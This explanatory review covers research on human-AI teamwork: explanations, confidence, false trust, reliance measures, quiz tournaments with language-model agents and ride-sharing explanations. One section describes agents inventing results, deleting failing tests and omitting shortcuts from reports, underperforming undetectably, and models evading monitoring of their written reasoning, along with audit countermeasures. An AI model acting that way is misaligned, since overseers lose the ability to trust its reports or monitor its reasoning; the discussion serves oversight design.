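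These averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answers more often in both cases. With 42 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a gain of 1 percentage point on the right answers offsets a loss of about 5 points on the wrong ones, so overall accuracy can stay the same while people get much worse at catching mistakes.

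The exception was the book reviews, where the same kind of explanation improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and participants found out after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught people to rely on it less.

Explanations may have added so little because the AI's confidence was already a good warning of mistakes, as it was with the scouting robot. In each set of reviews, seven of the eight mistakes were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence. The researchers also tried showing both sides only for those 25. People then agreed with those answers less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Since 18 of the 25 were right, anyone who became more sceptical of them all would have rejected some right answers too.

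The results on wrong answers come from only 23 mistakes, eight in each set of reviews and seven in the logic questions. Everyone doing a task saw the same mistakes, so a few unusually convincing explanations could have had a large effect on the results. The researchers also prepared the logic explanations themselves and invented an argument for each wrong option, so these arguments did not show how the AI had reached its answer. The highlights on the beer reviews came from software that estimates which words influenced the AI, but they had a similar effect.

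### When a person and an AI do better together

A person and an AI show what researchers call complementarity, or synergy, when they do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined results from many experiments to find out how common this is. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

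Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, which quotes from the study, reports that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well humans and AI performed together.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026, the analysis covered 420 papers. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

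This time, people did seem to gain more over working alone when the AI explained itself, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and synergy. If the AI is usually better than the person, an explanation can produce this gain just by making people accept more of the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Dividing the work between people and the AI was linked both to larger gains over people alone and to better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone.

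Some teams could not use the AI alone. For example, a planning agent can't carry a casualty, and the law may require a person to approve a decision. Comparing the team's results with the AI's alone is still useful, because it shows whether the person's judgement improves the AI's advice or makes it worse.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

A team's accuracy can't show whether people accepted more right advice or rejected more wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, describe two ways to distinguish the two. One measures how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right, and how often they keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong. The other classifies each decision as appropriate reliance, underreliance, overreliance or appropriate rejection.

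In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. In this invented example, a person working alone is right about 70 of 100 cases, and the AI is right about 80. The last two columns count the correct final decisions.

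| Who was right at first | Cases | With advice alone | With a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the person | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | 83 | 82 |

With advice alone, the person corrects 6 of the AI's mistakes and rejects 3 of its right answers, so the team gets 3 more answers right than the AI would alone. If she never changes an answer that she and the AI agree on, the team beats the AI only if she corrects more wrong answers than she rejects right ones. The team does better than she would alone only if the AI's advice fixes more of her mistakes than it causes.

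With the persuasive explanation, the person catches 3 of the AI's mistakes instead of 6. The team gains two right answers elsewhere, so its total falls by only one and it still beats both members. A researcher who looked only at the totals would see almost no change.

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI makes people less likely to correct it. The person then adds little, even when she knows better.

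Additional information can also increase acceptance without helping people spot mistakes. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Some participants could see both assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. People still followed the advice more often when they saw agreement. Seeing disagreement made no difference. Relying on agreement is reasonable in many real systems, where advice is more likely to be right when two sources agree.

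Written explanations also made people accept more advice, and their decisions became more accurate. When an AI is right three-quarters of the time, accepting more of its advice usually improves accuracy, even for someone who can't tell good advice from bad.

### Eight science problems, half answered wrongly

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. Four answers were right and four were wrong, so participants could not earn more by indiscriminately accepting more answers.

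There were 25 people in each of five groups:

- **Answer alone:** the problem and the model's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** also the full text that the model had generated while working towards its answer.
- **Summary:** a summary of that text, written by another model.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer was right, which a different model wrote afterwards.
- **For and against:** reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, also written afterwards by that other model.

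Palod and colleagues define **false trust** as the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

| | Answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| For and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

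They also report three standard measures. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, so it is the opposite of false trust. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct.

The share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from recall and accuracy. Since half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. When people saw only the answer, accuracy was 53.8% and recall was 60.9%, so they rejected 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% of the wrong answers and accepted the other 53.3%. Palod and colleagues also report this share directly, but their figures differ slightly from the calculated ones, perhaps because the measures were based on slightly different sets of responses.

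| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 54.0% |
| Summary | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 58.0% |
| For and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

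### Did the reasoning traces only persuade people?

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw reasoning traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the AI's right answers and almost exactly as many wrong ones as people who didn't. Accuracy was 60.4%, up from about 54%, and equal to that of people who saw arguments for and against. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative". If traces had only persuaded people, acceptance would have risen about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, and accuracy would have stayed near 54%.

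The one-sided explanations fit the conclusion better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. But they also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, so they must have contained some useful information.

Palod and colleagues also state that traces and explanations written afterwards increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their table false trust was highest with the answer alone. They attribute that high false trust to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave participants something to judge by.

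False trust is also an awkward measure of whether people reject wrong answers. With the traces, it fell from 47.3% to 41.9%, although people rejected no more wrong answers than before. They accepted more right answers, so wrong ones made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted. The measure also depends on how accurate the AI is. Someone who accepts every answer has 50% false trust in this experiment, but would have 10% with an AI that is right nine times out of ten.

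Compared with traces, arguments for and against lowered the share of wrong answers people accepted from 54.2% to 46.9%, but people also accepted fewer right answers. With half the answers wrong, the two effects cancel out. If the AI were right about 90 of 100 answers and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, arguments for and against would prevent people from accepting 0.7 wrong answers but make them reject 6.6 more right ones. This would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a drug dose, but probably not for which of two streets a crew should search first.

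The evidence for any of these differences is weak. Palod and colleagues compared each of the other groups only with the people who saw arguments for and against. Two differences in people's judgements were significant. People who saw the answer alone judged less accurately than the for-and-against group (p = 0.032), and people who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). The for-and-against group did not differ significantly in accepting wrong answers from people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.156) or people who saw traces (p = 0.139).

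No test compares traces or one-sided explanations with the answer alone, and the claim about persuasion depends on that comparison. The two significant results come from twelve comparisons, so one could easily be due to chance. Because the groups were small, the true rate of accepting wrong answers could be about 10 percentage points higher or lower than each figure in the table.

People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations were faithful. People said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided explanations came from a model that had played no part in producing the answers, so they could not describe how R1 had reached them. The traces came from R1, but Palod and colleagues cite research showing that traces may not describe what a model did.

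Even a trace that people found unhelpful may have helped them spot a wrong answer. When people found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. They may have noticed that the reasoning was confused, which would be another sign that the traces were informative. Or they may have rejected the answer for some other reason and then called the trace unhelpful.

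### Being able to check the answer

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The accuracy of their judgements varied a great deal with what they said.

| | Already knew the answer | Might work it out with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
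| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| For and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation. Arguments for and against may have led them to doubt what they knew, though Palod and colleagues don't say how few responses these figures are based on. People who knew the answer had to write it down before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more careful. Among people who couldn't solve the problem, traces gave the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust, although Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against to people who are unsure.

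The gap between 80% and 47% with the answer alone is far larger than any overall difference between the explanations. Checking an explanation of a hard problem often takes as much knowledge as checking the answer. In one calculus example from the study, the AI had correctly solved an integral. The case against its answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get a sign wrong. Those mistakes are possible with almost any integral, and a reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether the AI made either one.

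Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's ability to verify a claim predicts their reliance on an AI better than explanations do. If so, an agent should give people something they can check using what they already know. For example, a person who can't calculate how a fire will spread may still recognise a blocked door in a photograph.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI that searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by another AI. It was right 87.7% of the time. People were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when several people voted on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

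The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on those 280 sentences. One group saw only search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, this group was correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the group was correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, which was not a significant difference. Having people with this help judge the doubtful sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

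Other people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence. They were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Showing people explanations for opposite verdicts avoided this harm, but did not help when the AI was right. Arguments on both sides worked less well here than in the study of science problems, perhaps because people could look up the facts themselves.

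Unsurprisingly, people didn't follow the AI's wrong verdicts when they couldn't see them. The AI's choice of quotations could still have misled them, but on average it didn't. Hiding the verdict is harder in a rescue than in fact-checking, because a coordinator with a few seconds to choose a road needs a recommendation and may not have time to reach her own conclusion from five photographs. The agent could show its evidence first and its recommendation a moment later, though Jain and colleagues did not test that.

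The benefit disappeared in a later round with more practised people. Those without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI's full output reduced it. A team may therefore have to change what its agents show people as those people gain experience.

### Learning to trust an agent by working with it

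People may not need an agent to explain itself if they can learn from experience when it is likely to be wrong. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues this for dangerous work such as medicine and especially war. He thinks people should see themselves as handlers of AI systems rather than users, much as soldiers handle combat dogs.

Wood starts from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's finding that people use the word "trust" for four qualities: being capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. A system can show most of these without anyone understanding how it works. If a targeting system does its job in every test, it is capable, and the more varied the tests, the more reliable it seems. If it also holds back whenever civilians are nearby, people may reasonably call it ethical. People trust each other without seeing into each other's minds, so Wood concludes that trust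 doesn't require transparency.

He also argues that explanations can't create trust by themselves, because people must trust an explanation before it can reassure them. A system whose explanations sometimes turn out wrong may lose more trust than one that never offered explanations.

Handlers would instead get to know the system by working with it while its developers train it, seeing what data it learns from, and trying to trick or break it. They would go with it on missions and help to repair it afterwards. A dog's handler gets a feel for when the dog is likely to misbehave, and Wood expects an AI's handler to develop something similar. The handler could then make quick decisions when there is no time to read an explanation. The handler would also be responsible for what the system does, and could refuse to use it.

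Wood offers no experiment with AI handlers, but other results give his view some support. The participants who classified book reviews seem to have learned from the AI's obvious mistakes. The students who worked with the scouting robot were better at naming its faulty part when they had to learn from its behaviour instead of its confidence messages. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues also emphasise in *Beyond Accuracy* that people need to know an AI's error boundary, meaning when it makes mistakes. People can learn this boundary from experience if it is simple and stable, as when a camera always fails in smoke.

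An intuitive feel for a system can be wrong, however. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but admits in a footnote that owners are not always better at predicting what the animals will do. Familiarity, like persuasive explanations, can thus produce trust without making it accurate. An AI can also change overnight with a software update, whereas a dog usually doesn't change so suddenly. Wood also points out that one mistake in a networked AI can spread to many machines at once.

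A team that formed this morning has no such experience to draw on, and its members can't have helped train an agent that another organisation has just lent them. A few successes during the day prove little, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The firefighter who wanted to be 99% sure that a robot would hold a door open would need to see it succeed about 300 times in a row to be 95% confident that it fails no more than 1% of the time. Those trials would also have to resemble the fire she is about to enter.

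Unusual cases are a problem even for an experienced handler. Wood accepts that nobody can be sure how an AI will behave in a new environment. A track record can show that an agent is right 95% of the time, but not whether it is wrong in a particular case. To judge that, a person needs information about the case itself, such as the reading that a recommendation depends on. Wood allows that explanations could help handlers who already know a system, but warns that they could also give a false sense of security and dull a handler's intuitions. He leaves the question of which happens more often to experiments.

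A new team could rely on someone who already has experience with its agent. The emergency services could train a few handlers for each type of agent and send one with it, much as a dog arrives with its handler. The other members could then ask the handler when the agent recommends something odd. If the handler had never seen the situation either, they would still need evidence they could check for themselves, such as a recent photograph of the road.

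## Language models as members of a team

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two quiz tournaments with agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 games with 16 agents. They had a few hours to get to know the agents, whereas the handlers Wood describes would have months. The players had to decide whether to let an agent answer by itself and whether to accept its suggestions. Few earlier studies had looked at both decisions in the same people.

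### The rules of the quiz

Each team had up to three people and two agents. Teams took turns picking their agents, with the lowest-scoring team choosing first. The agents had nicknames, such as Magicarp, that hid which models they used, so players could judge the agents only by how they played.

A game had 20 opening questions, each a series of clues that became easier. Any person or agent could buzz in at any point. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one shut the whole team out of that question and lost the team 5 points if it came before the question ended. An agent that buzzed too early hurt its whole team, which could mute it for the rest of the game. One agent heard a clue about "a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat" and answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent at once.

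The team that answered an opening question correctly got a three-part bonus question. For each part, the people first agreed on an answer. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence and short explanation before giving a final answer. Even muted agents made suggestions on bonus questions. For one question, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The people chose nitrogen, which was correct. One agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the team stayed with nitrogen.

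### How the teams scored

On the opening questions, 29.4% of the agents' answers were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the people's. Teams muted agents mainly because of recent mistakes. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by never muting anyone. Most mutes (73%) came later than someone who knew all the questions and answers in advance would have made them, but a real team can't know that an agent will fail until it has seen it fail. Another 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average, perhaps because teams gave up on an agent after a bad start.

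On the bonus questions, the teams did better than either people or AI alone.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The people, before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent for each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that this kind of synergy is uncommon. The tournament's conditions favored it, because the question writers tried to write questions that neither side could easily answer alone but where each side's strengths made up for the other's weaknesses. The players also knew the game well and had two agents to compare.

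The people seem to have relied on the agents very well. When their first answer was right, they gave it up for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. When it was wrong and an agent had the right one, they failed to take it 3.9% of the time. But most of these decisions were easy. In 604 of the 666 cases where people started with the right answer, at least one agent agreed with them. In the other 62, they gave it up 8 times (12.9%). In 820 of the 998 cases where an agent could have corrected them, they were unsure or had no answer, so they had little to lose by taking the agent's. When they were confident in their wrong answer, they turned down the right one 16.9% of the time. These counts are approximate, since they add up to 1,664 and the study recorded only 1,440 bonus decisions.

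An agent could do harm by agreeing with the people on its team. In 31 cases, one agent agreed with the people's wrong answer while the other agent had the right one. The people kept their wrong answer in 20 of these cases, which were about half of all the times a team missed an agent's help.

### What the players went by

A researcher with quiz experience watched recordings of the games and noted what players mentioned when they changed an answer. The counts below come from the percentages in the paper's appendix, which differ slightly from those in its main text.

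| What the team went by | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents agreed | 375 | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An agent's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| Nothing clear | 22 | 50.0% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An agent's confidence | 11 | 54.5% |

The analysis includes only decisions where the people or an agent had the right answer. It leaves out the times when both agents made the same mistake and the people didn't have the right answer either, so the 100% doesn't mean that two agreeing agents were always right.

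Eleven decisions are too few to show much about confidence, but a wider analysis supports the same conclusion. When people and agents disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher confidence score did about as well as chance. Different developers had built the agents, and a score of 93% from one agent did not mean the same as 93% from another. The scouting robot's confidence was more useful because people only had to compare it with the same robot's confidence in other buildings.

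Explanations worked best when players could check them against the question. In one game, one agent, Magicarp, agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while the other agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because the other agent had cited the text of the question. The team switched to that agent's answer, which was correct.

Gor and colleagues then looked for features of explanations that correlated with right answers or with the players' choices. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, but these features were weak signs that the answer was right. Ratings of how well the agent had understood the question were a better sign. They predicted whether its answer was right 76% of the time, though always predicting a right answer would have been correct about 59%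 of the time. The ratings came from another language model, GPT-4o, which may have rated explanations higher when it recognised the answer as correct. Of the leading features, only citing specific clues as evidence correlated with both right answers and the players' choices. Players also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited clues.

These results are only correlations, because the researchers did not vary the explanations or the confidence scores. An agent that cites clues may also be better at quizzes, and an easy question may produce both a high confidence score and a clear explanation. The recordings also capture only the reasons players said aloud. A researcher could test the effect of a citation by showing the same answer to some teams with the citation and to others without it.

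The players got better at choosing between agents. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% of the time by the end. This fits Wood's view that people can learn when to trust an AI by working with it, though the questions also changed from round to round.

### An assistant that shows its plan first

An assistant that spends money or books flights can do damage before anyone sees the result, whereas a quiz player can reject a bad answer before it counts. Some assistants therefore show a plan and wait before carrying it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in such an assistant's work helps people trust it more appropriately and get better results from it.

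The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, excluding the rest mainly because they had failed attention checks. Everyone worked on six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model at the time. It wrote a numbered plan and turned each main step into one action, such as a payment. People in a pilot study had considered the first three tasks riskier. The plans for those tasks were all flawed, while the other three plans were correct.

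Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as it came up, some could do both, and some neither. After each stage, they said whether they trusted the assistant to get the task right. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a good plan or a correct result, or distrusted a bad one.

| | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
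| Quality of the final plan (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the execution | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The figures for trust in the execution exclude tasks where editing had made the plan worse. Taking part had no significant effect on either kind of calibrated trust or on how many results were correct overall.

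People's judgements of the plans were no better than chance. The results for each task imply that people who could read the plan but not edit it trusted flawed and correct plans equally often, 87% of the time, so reading the plan apparently did not help them tell the two apart.

Editing improved the flawed plan for exchanging currency but made the correct plans worse. On the alarm task, people who couldn't edit the plan got the right result about 92% of the time, compared with 78% for those who could. Editing can't improve a perfect plan, so whether it helps on average depends on how many plans need it, which was half of them in this study.

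Having people approve the assistant's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Most people who could change its actions still didn't get the right trip, but 22% to 23% did, compared with 3% to 6% of the others.

Taking part was also harder work. It made people less confident in the stage they had worked on, although their trust was as well calibrated as anyone else's.

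### A plan that looked right

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The assistant's plan had two main steps, logging in and making the transactions. The second step listed both transactions with the right amounts and ended by confirming that the sale of dollars had succeeded.

The software never made that sale because it turned each main step into a single action, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped. A person could prevent this by pressing a button that split the second step in two. The tutorial had explained the rule, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions. Among those who couldn't edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it.

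The plan accurately described what the user wanted, but it omitted how the software would carry it out, which a person had to know to find the fault. Trust fell after the assistant acted, but 52% to 56% of the people who couldn't edit the plan still trusted the execution, which had failed every time. People who approved actions could change the assistant's next action, but they could not add the missing sale.

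He and colleagues suggest showing the action the assistant expects to take beside each step of the plan. In this case, the screen would have listed a login and one purchase, making the missing sale easier to notice. HAC-ER's drone operators could similarly see the expected completion times before launching a changed plan.

The money was imaginary, and people earned only an extra £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, so they might check a real transfer more carefully. The rule about one action per step was specific to this assistant, but people who use other assistants face a similar problem when a plan describes a goal sensibly and the software does something narrower.

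### Judging work that nobody watched

The assistant in that study took only a few actions, and people could look at each one. An agent that works for hours may take thousands, and the person who assigned the job often sees only a report at the end, so she has to judge the work largely by the agent's own account.

Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed systems that use language models for scientific research and found that in most of them, people set the goals and check the output. Emami and colleagues consider it inadequate to check the output only at the end, because these agents sometimes invent data or results. They want scientists to be able to step in during the work and inspect the agent's logs and code.

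An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini ten research tasks and a way to ask the user questions. Even when its instructions encouraged questions, it asked only one across all ten tasks. When something it needed was unavailable, it tended to make an assumption and carry on. When told to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. Every question got an automatic reply telling the agent to continue, so the drop doesn't show that asking is harmful. But anyone reading such an agent's final report needs to know which assumptions it made, and the report may not list them.

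The scouting robot's explanations came from the same numbers as its advice, so they were faithful to its calculations. A language model's report is more text from the model, and nothing guarantees that it matches what the model did. The same is true of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which developers read to monitor the models.

OpenAI found that its Astra class of language models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly in tests that told them to. It concluded that auditors need other methods in addition to reading that reasoning.

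An account can also be unfaithful because of what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. An agent might correctly report that all the tests passed and not mention that it had deleted the two that failed. Training could make this worse if it uses ratings from the agent's teammates, and they give lower ratings to reports that admit shortcuts. The agent may then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

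People need some evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a log kept by separate software or a test that the agent can't change. They can also check a random sample of the work. If an agent took a hidden shortcut in 5% of its steps, checking 20 steps would catch at least one shortcut 64% of the time, and checking 60 would catch one 95% of the time. The agent shouldn't know which steps someone will check, and the person checking has to be able to recognise a shortcut.

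Checking a sample of an agent's work might not reveal that it did worse than it could have, because each step might look like an honest attempt. The difference might show up only over many similar tasks. A team that has only one report to go on could occasionally give the same job to a second agent or a person and compare the results.

### Guidelines for mixed teams

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2026) turns research on working with language models into 24 guidelines. Some are for the agent, and others are for the people who work with it, the designers of the team, or the organisation that runs it. Developers can put the agent's guidelines into its instructions or its training.

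The researchers began with a workshop, where 15 experts on human-AI teams discussed what such guidelines should cover. They then searched a computing library, kept 93 of the 241 papers they found, and drew 481 recommendations from those 93. They grouped these with the ideas from the workshop into 27 guidelines. Ten more experts applied these to imaginary failures by a health, coding, legal or travel assistant, and rated how clear and relevant the guidelines were. The researchers then merged overlapping guidelines, which left 24.

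Several of the guidelines concern explanation:

- Team members should tell each other what they can and can't do.
- The agent should give its data sources, indicate how uncertain it is, and offer a way to give feedback.
- It should communicate plainly and focus on what needs doing.
- It should work transparently, so that the team knows what is going on.

The experts did not want an agent to explain everything. One said at the workshop, "You don't want to [get] an explanation for every click". Others worried that step-by-step explanations and lists of sources could lead people to rely too much on an agent. In response, Yurrita and colleagues changed "Provide explanations for output verification" to "Provide information for output verification".

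The guidelines draw on experiments only indirectly. All 93 papers reported empirical research, but some recommendations were suggestions made in the papers, and Yurrita and colleagues derived others from the results, including interviews and comments. An online appendix lists the source of each guideline. Nobody has yet compared teams that follow the guidelines with teams that don't, and the experts' ratings can't show whether following the guidelines would improve decisions.

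Other experiments support some of the guidelines more than others. Providing sources has the most support, because quotations from web pages helped people check facts in Jain and colleagues' first round, though not after people had more practice. Indicating uncertainty helped people who worked with one scouting robot, but was of little use to quiz players comparing agents from different developers. A team with several agents would first have to put the agents' confidence scores on a common scale. Another guideline recommends that people and agents break down a task together. When He and colleagues tested something similar by letting people edit the assistant's plan, they found no consistent benefit.

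The experts found the guidelines more relevant to workplaces than to consumers. One asked about the travel assistant, "Who is the team here?" Someone who books one trip has little chance to learn an agent's habits, so guidelines about learning from each other over time don't help them much.

Yurrita and colleagues assume that the agent is technically able to follow its guidelines. But an agent told to work transparently may still leave a shortcut it took out of its report. The organisation could have separate software record the agent's actions, then compare that record with the agent's reports during the periodic audits that another guideline recommends.

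## Explaining an outcome that several parties produced together

Separate software can record what each team member did, but the result may be one that no member chose. When three people share a taxi, the route and the price depend on where they are all going, and each might have preferred a different route. Asking each party for its reasons isn't enough, because no one party's reasons explain the whole result. An agent's account of its own part may also be wrong. *TriEx* (2026) reports systematic mismatches between what language-model agents said, believed and did in strategic games.

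### Explaining a compromise

*AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) proposed a line of research on explaining decisions that affect several people with conflicting wishes. A doctor and a diagnostic system share the goal of a correct diagnosis, but a taxi passenger can't assume that the software was designed to find the best ride for her, because it also serves other passengers.

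In one of their examples, the software suggests that Bob share a taxi with Alice. The ride will take 30 minutes and cost him $25, and he is upset that the taxi will drop Alice off first. The software could tell him any of the following:

- Alice's stop is on his route and adds only 5 minutes to his trip.
- Dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers.
- Alice teaches at 8 a.m. and would be late.
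- Alice is paying $30.
- Sharing saves him $10.

The first two together explain the compromise best, by comparing 5 minutes of his time with 15 of hers. The $10 may please him, but it has nothing to do with the order of the stops. Alice's fare and timetable are private, and she may not want a stranger to know where she will be at 8 a.m.

Leaving out the private detail doesn't always protect it. In another example from Kraus and colleagues, Alice and Bob must each teach for four hours on the same day, at different times. Alice can teach from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. and Bob from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. The software gives Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4, although Alice would rather not start before 10 and Bob would rather finish by 3. If each has to teach four hours in a row, no other timetable works. That explanation would be true and useful to Bob, but he could then work out that Alice can't teach from 1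 to 5, since otherwise he could have taken 9 to 1. Kraus and colleagues ask whether the software should tell Bob about Alice's constraint if they are friends, and if they have never met.

One proposal is for software to generate several possible explanations and choose the one it predicts will satisfy the person most, based on data about how people reacted to earlier explanations. Its proponents assume that every explanation is true, but they list truthfulness and the ethics of concealing information among the problems to solve.

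### Three riders and one fare

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cleo share a taxi that costs €30. Separate taxis would have cost them €20, €15 and €10, or €45 in total. The software splits the fare in proportion to those prices, so each person pays two-thirds of their separate fare. It could have used other rules.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate taxis | €20 | €15 | €10 |
| **In proportion to separate fares** | €13.33 | €10 | €6.67 |
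| Equal shares | €10 | €10 | €10 |
| Equal savings | €15 | €10 | €5 |
| Shapley value | €14 | €10.50 | €5.50 |

Ben has little reason to care which rule the software uses. Equal shares would suit Ana best but save Cleo nothing, and Cleo would do best with equal savings.

The software could send Cleo this message: "You pay €6.67. A taxi to yourself would have cost €10, and everyone in this car pays two-thirds of what they would have paid alone. Sharing added 6 minutes to your trip." The message is faithful because it gives the rule that produced the price, and useful because Cleo can weigh the €3.33 she saved against the 6 minutes. She can also check the €10 fare with another taxi company.

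The message deliberately leaves out the €30 total. If Cleo knew it, she could work out that the other two riders' separate fares add up to €35. She couldn't work out each fare, but if she had shared with only one person, the same calculation would give her that person's exact fare and roughly how far they were travelling. This matters because riders already give up a good deal of privacy. Hesselmann, Gertheiss and Müller note in *Ride Sharing & Data Privacy* that riders' personal information passes to other participants, while the service usually tells them little or nothing about how private it is.

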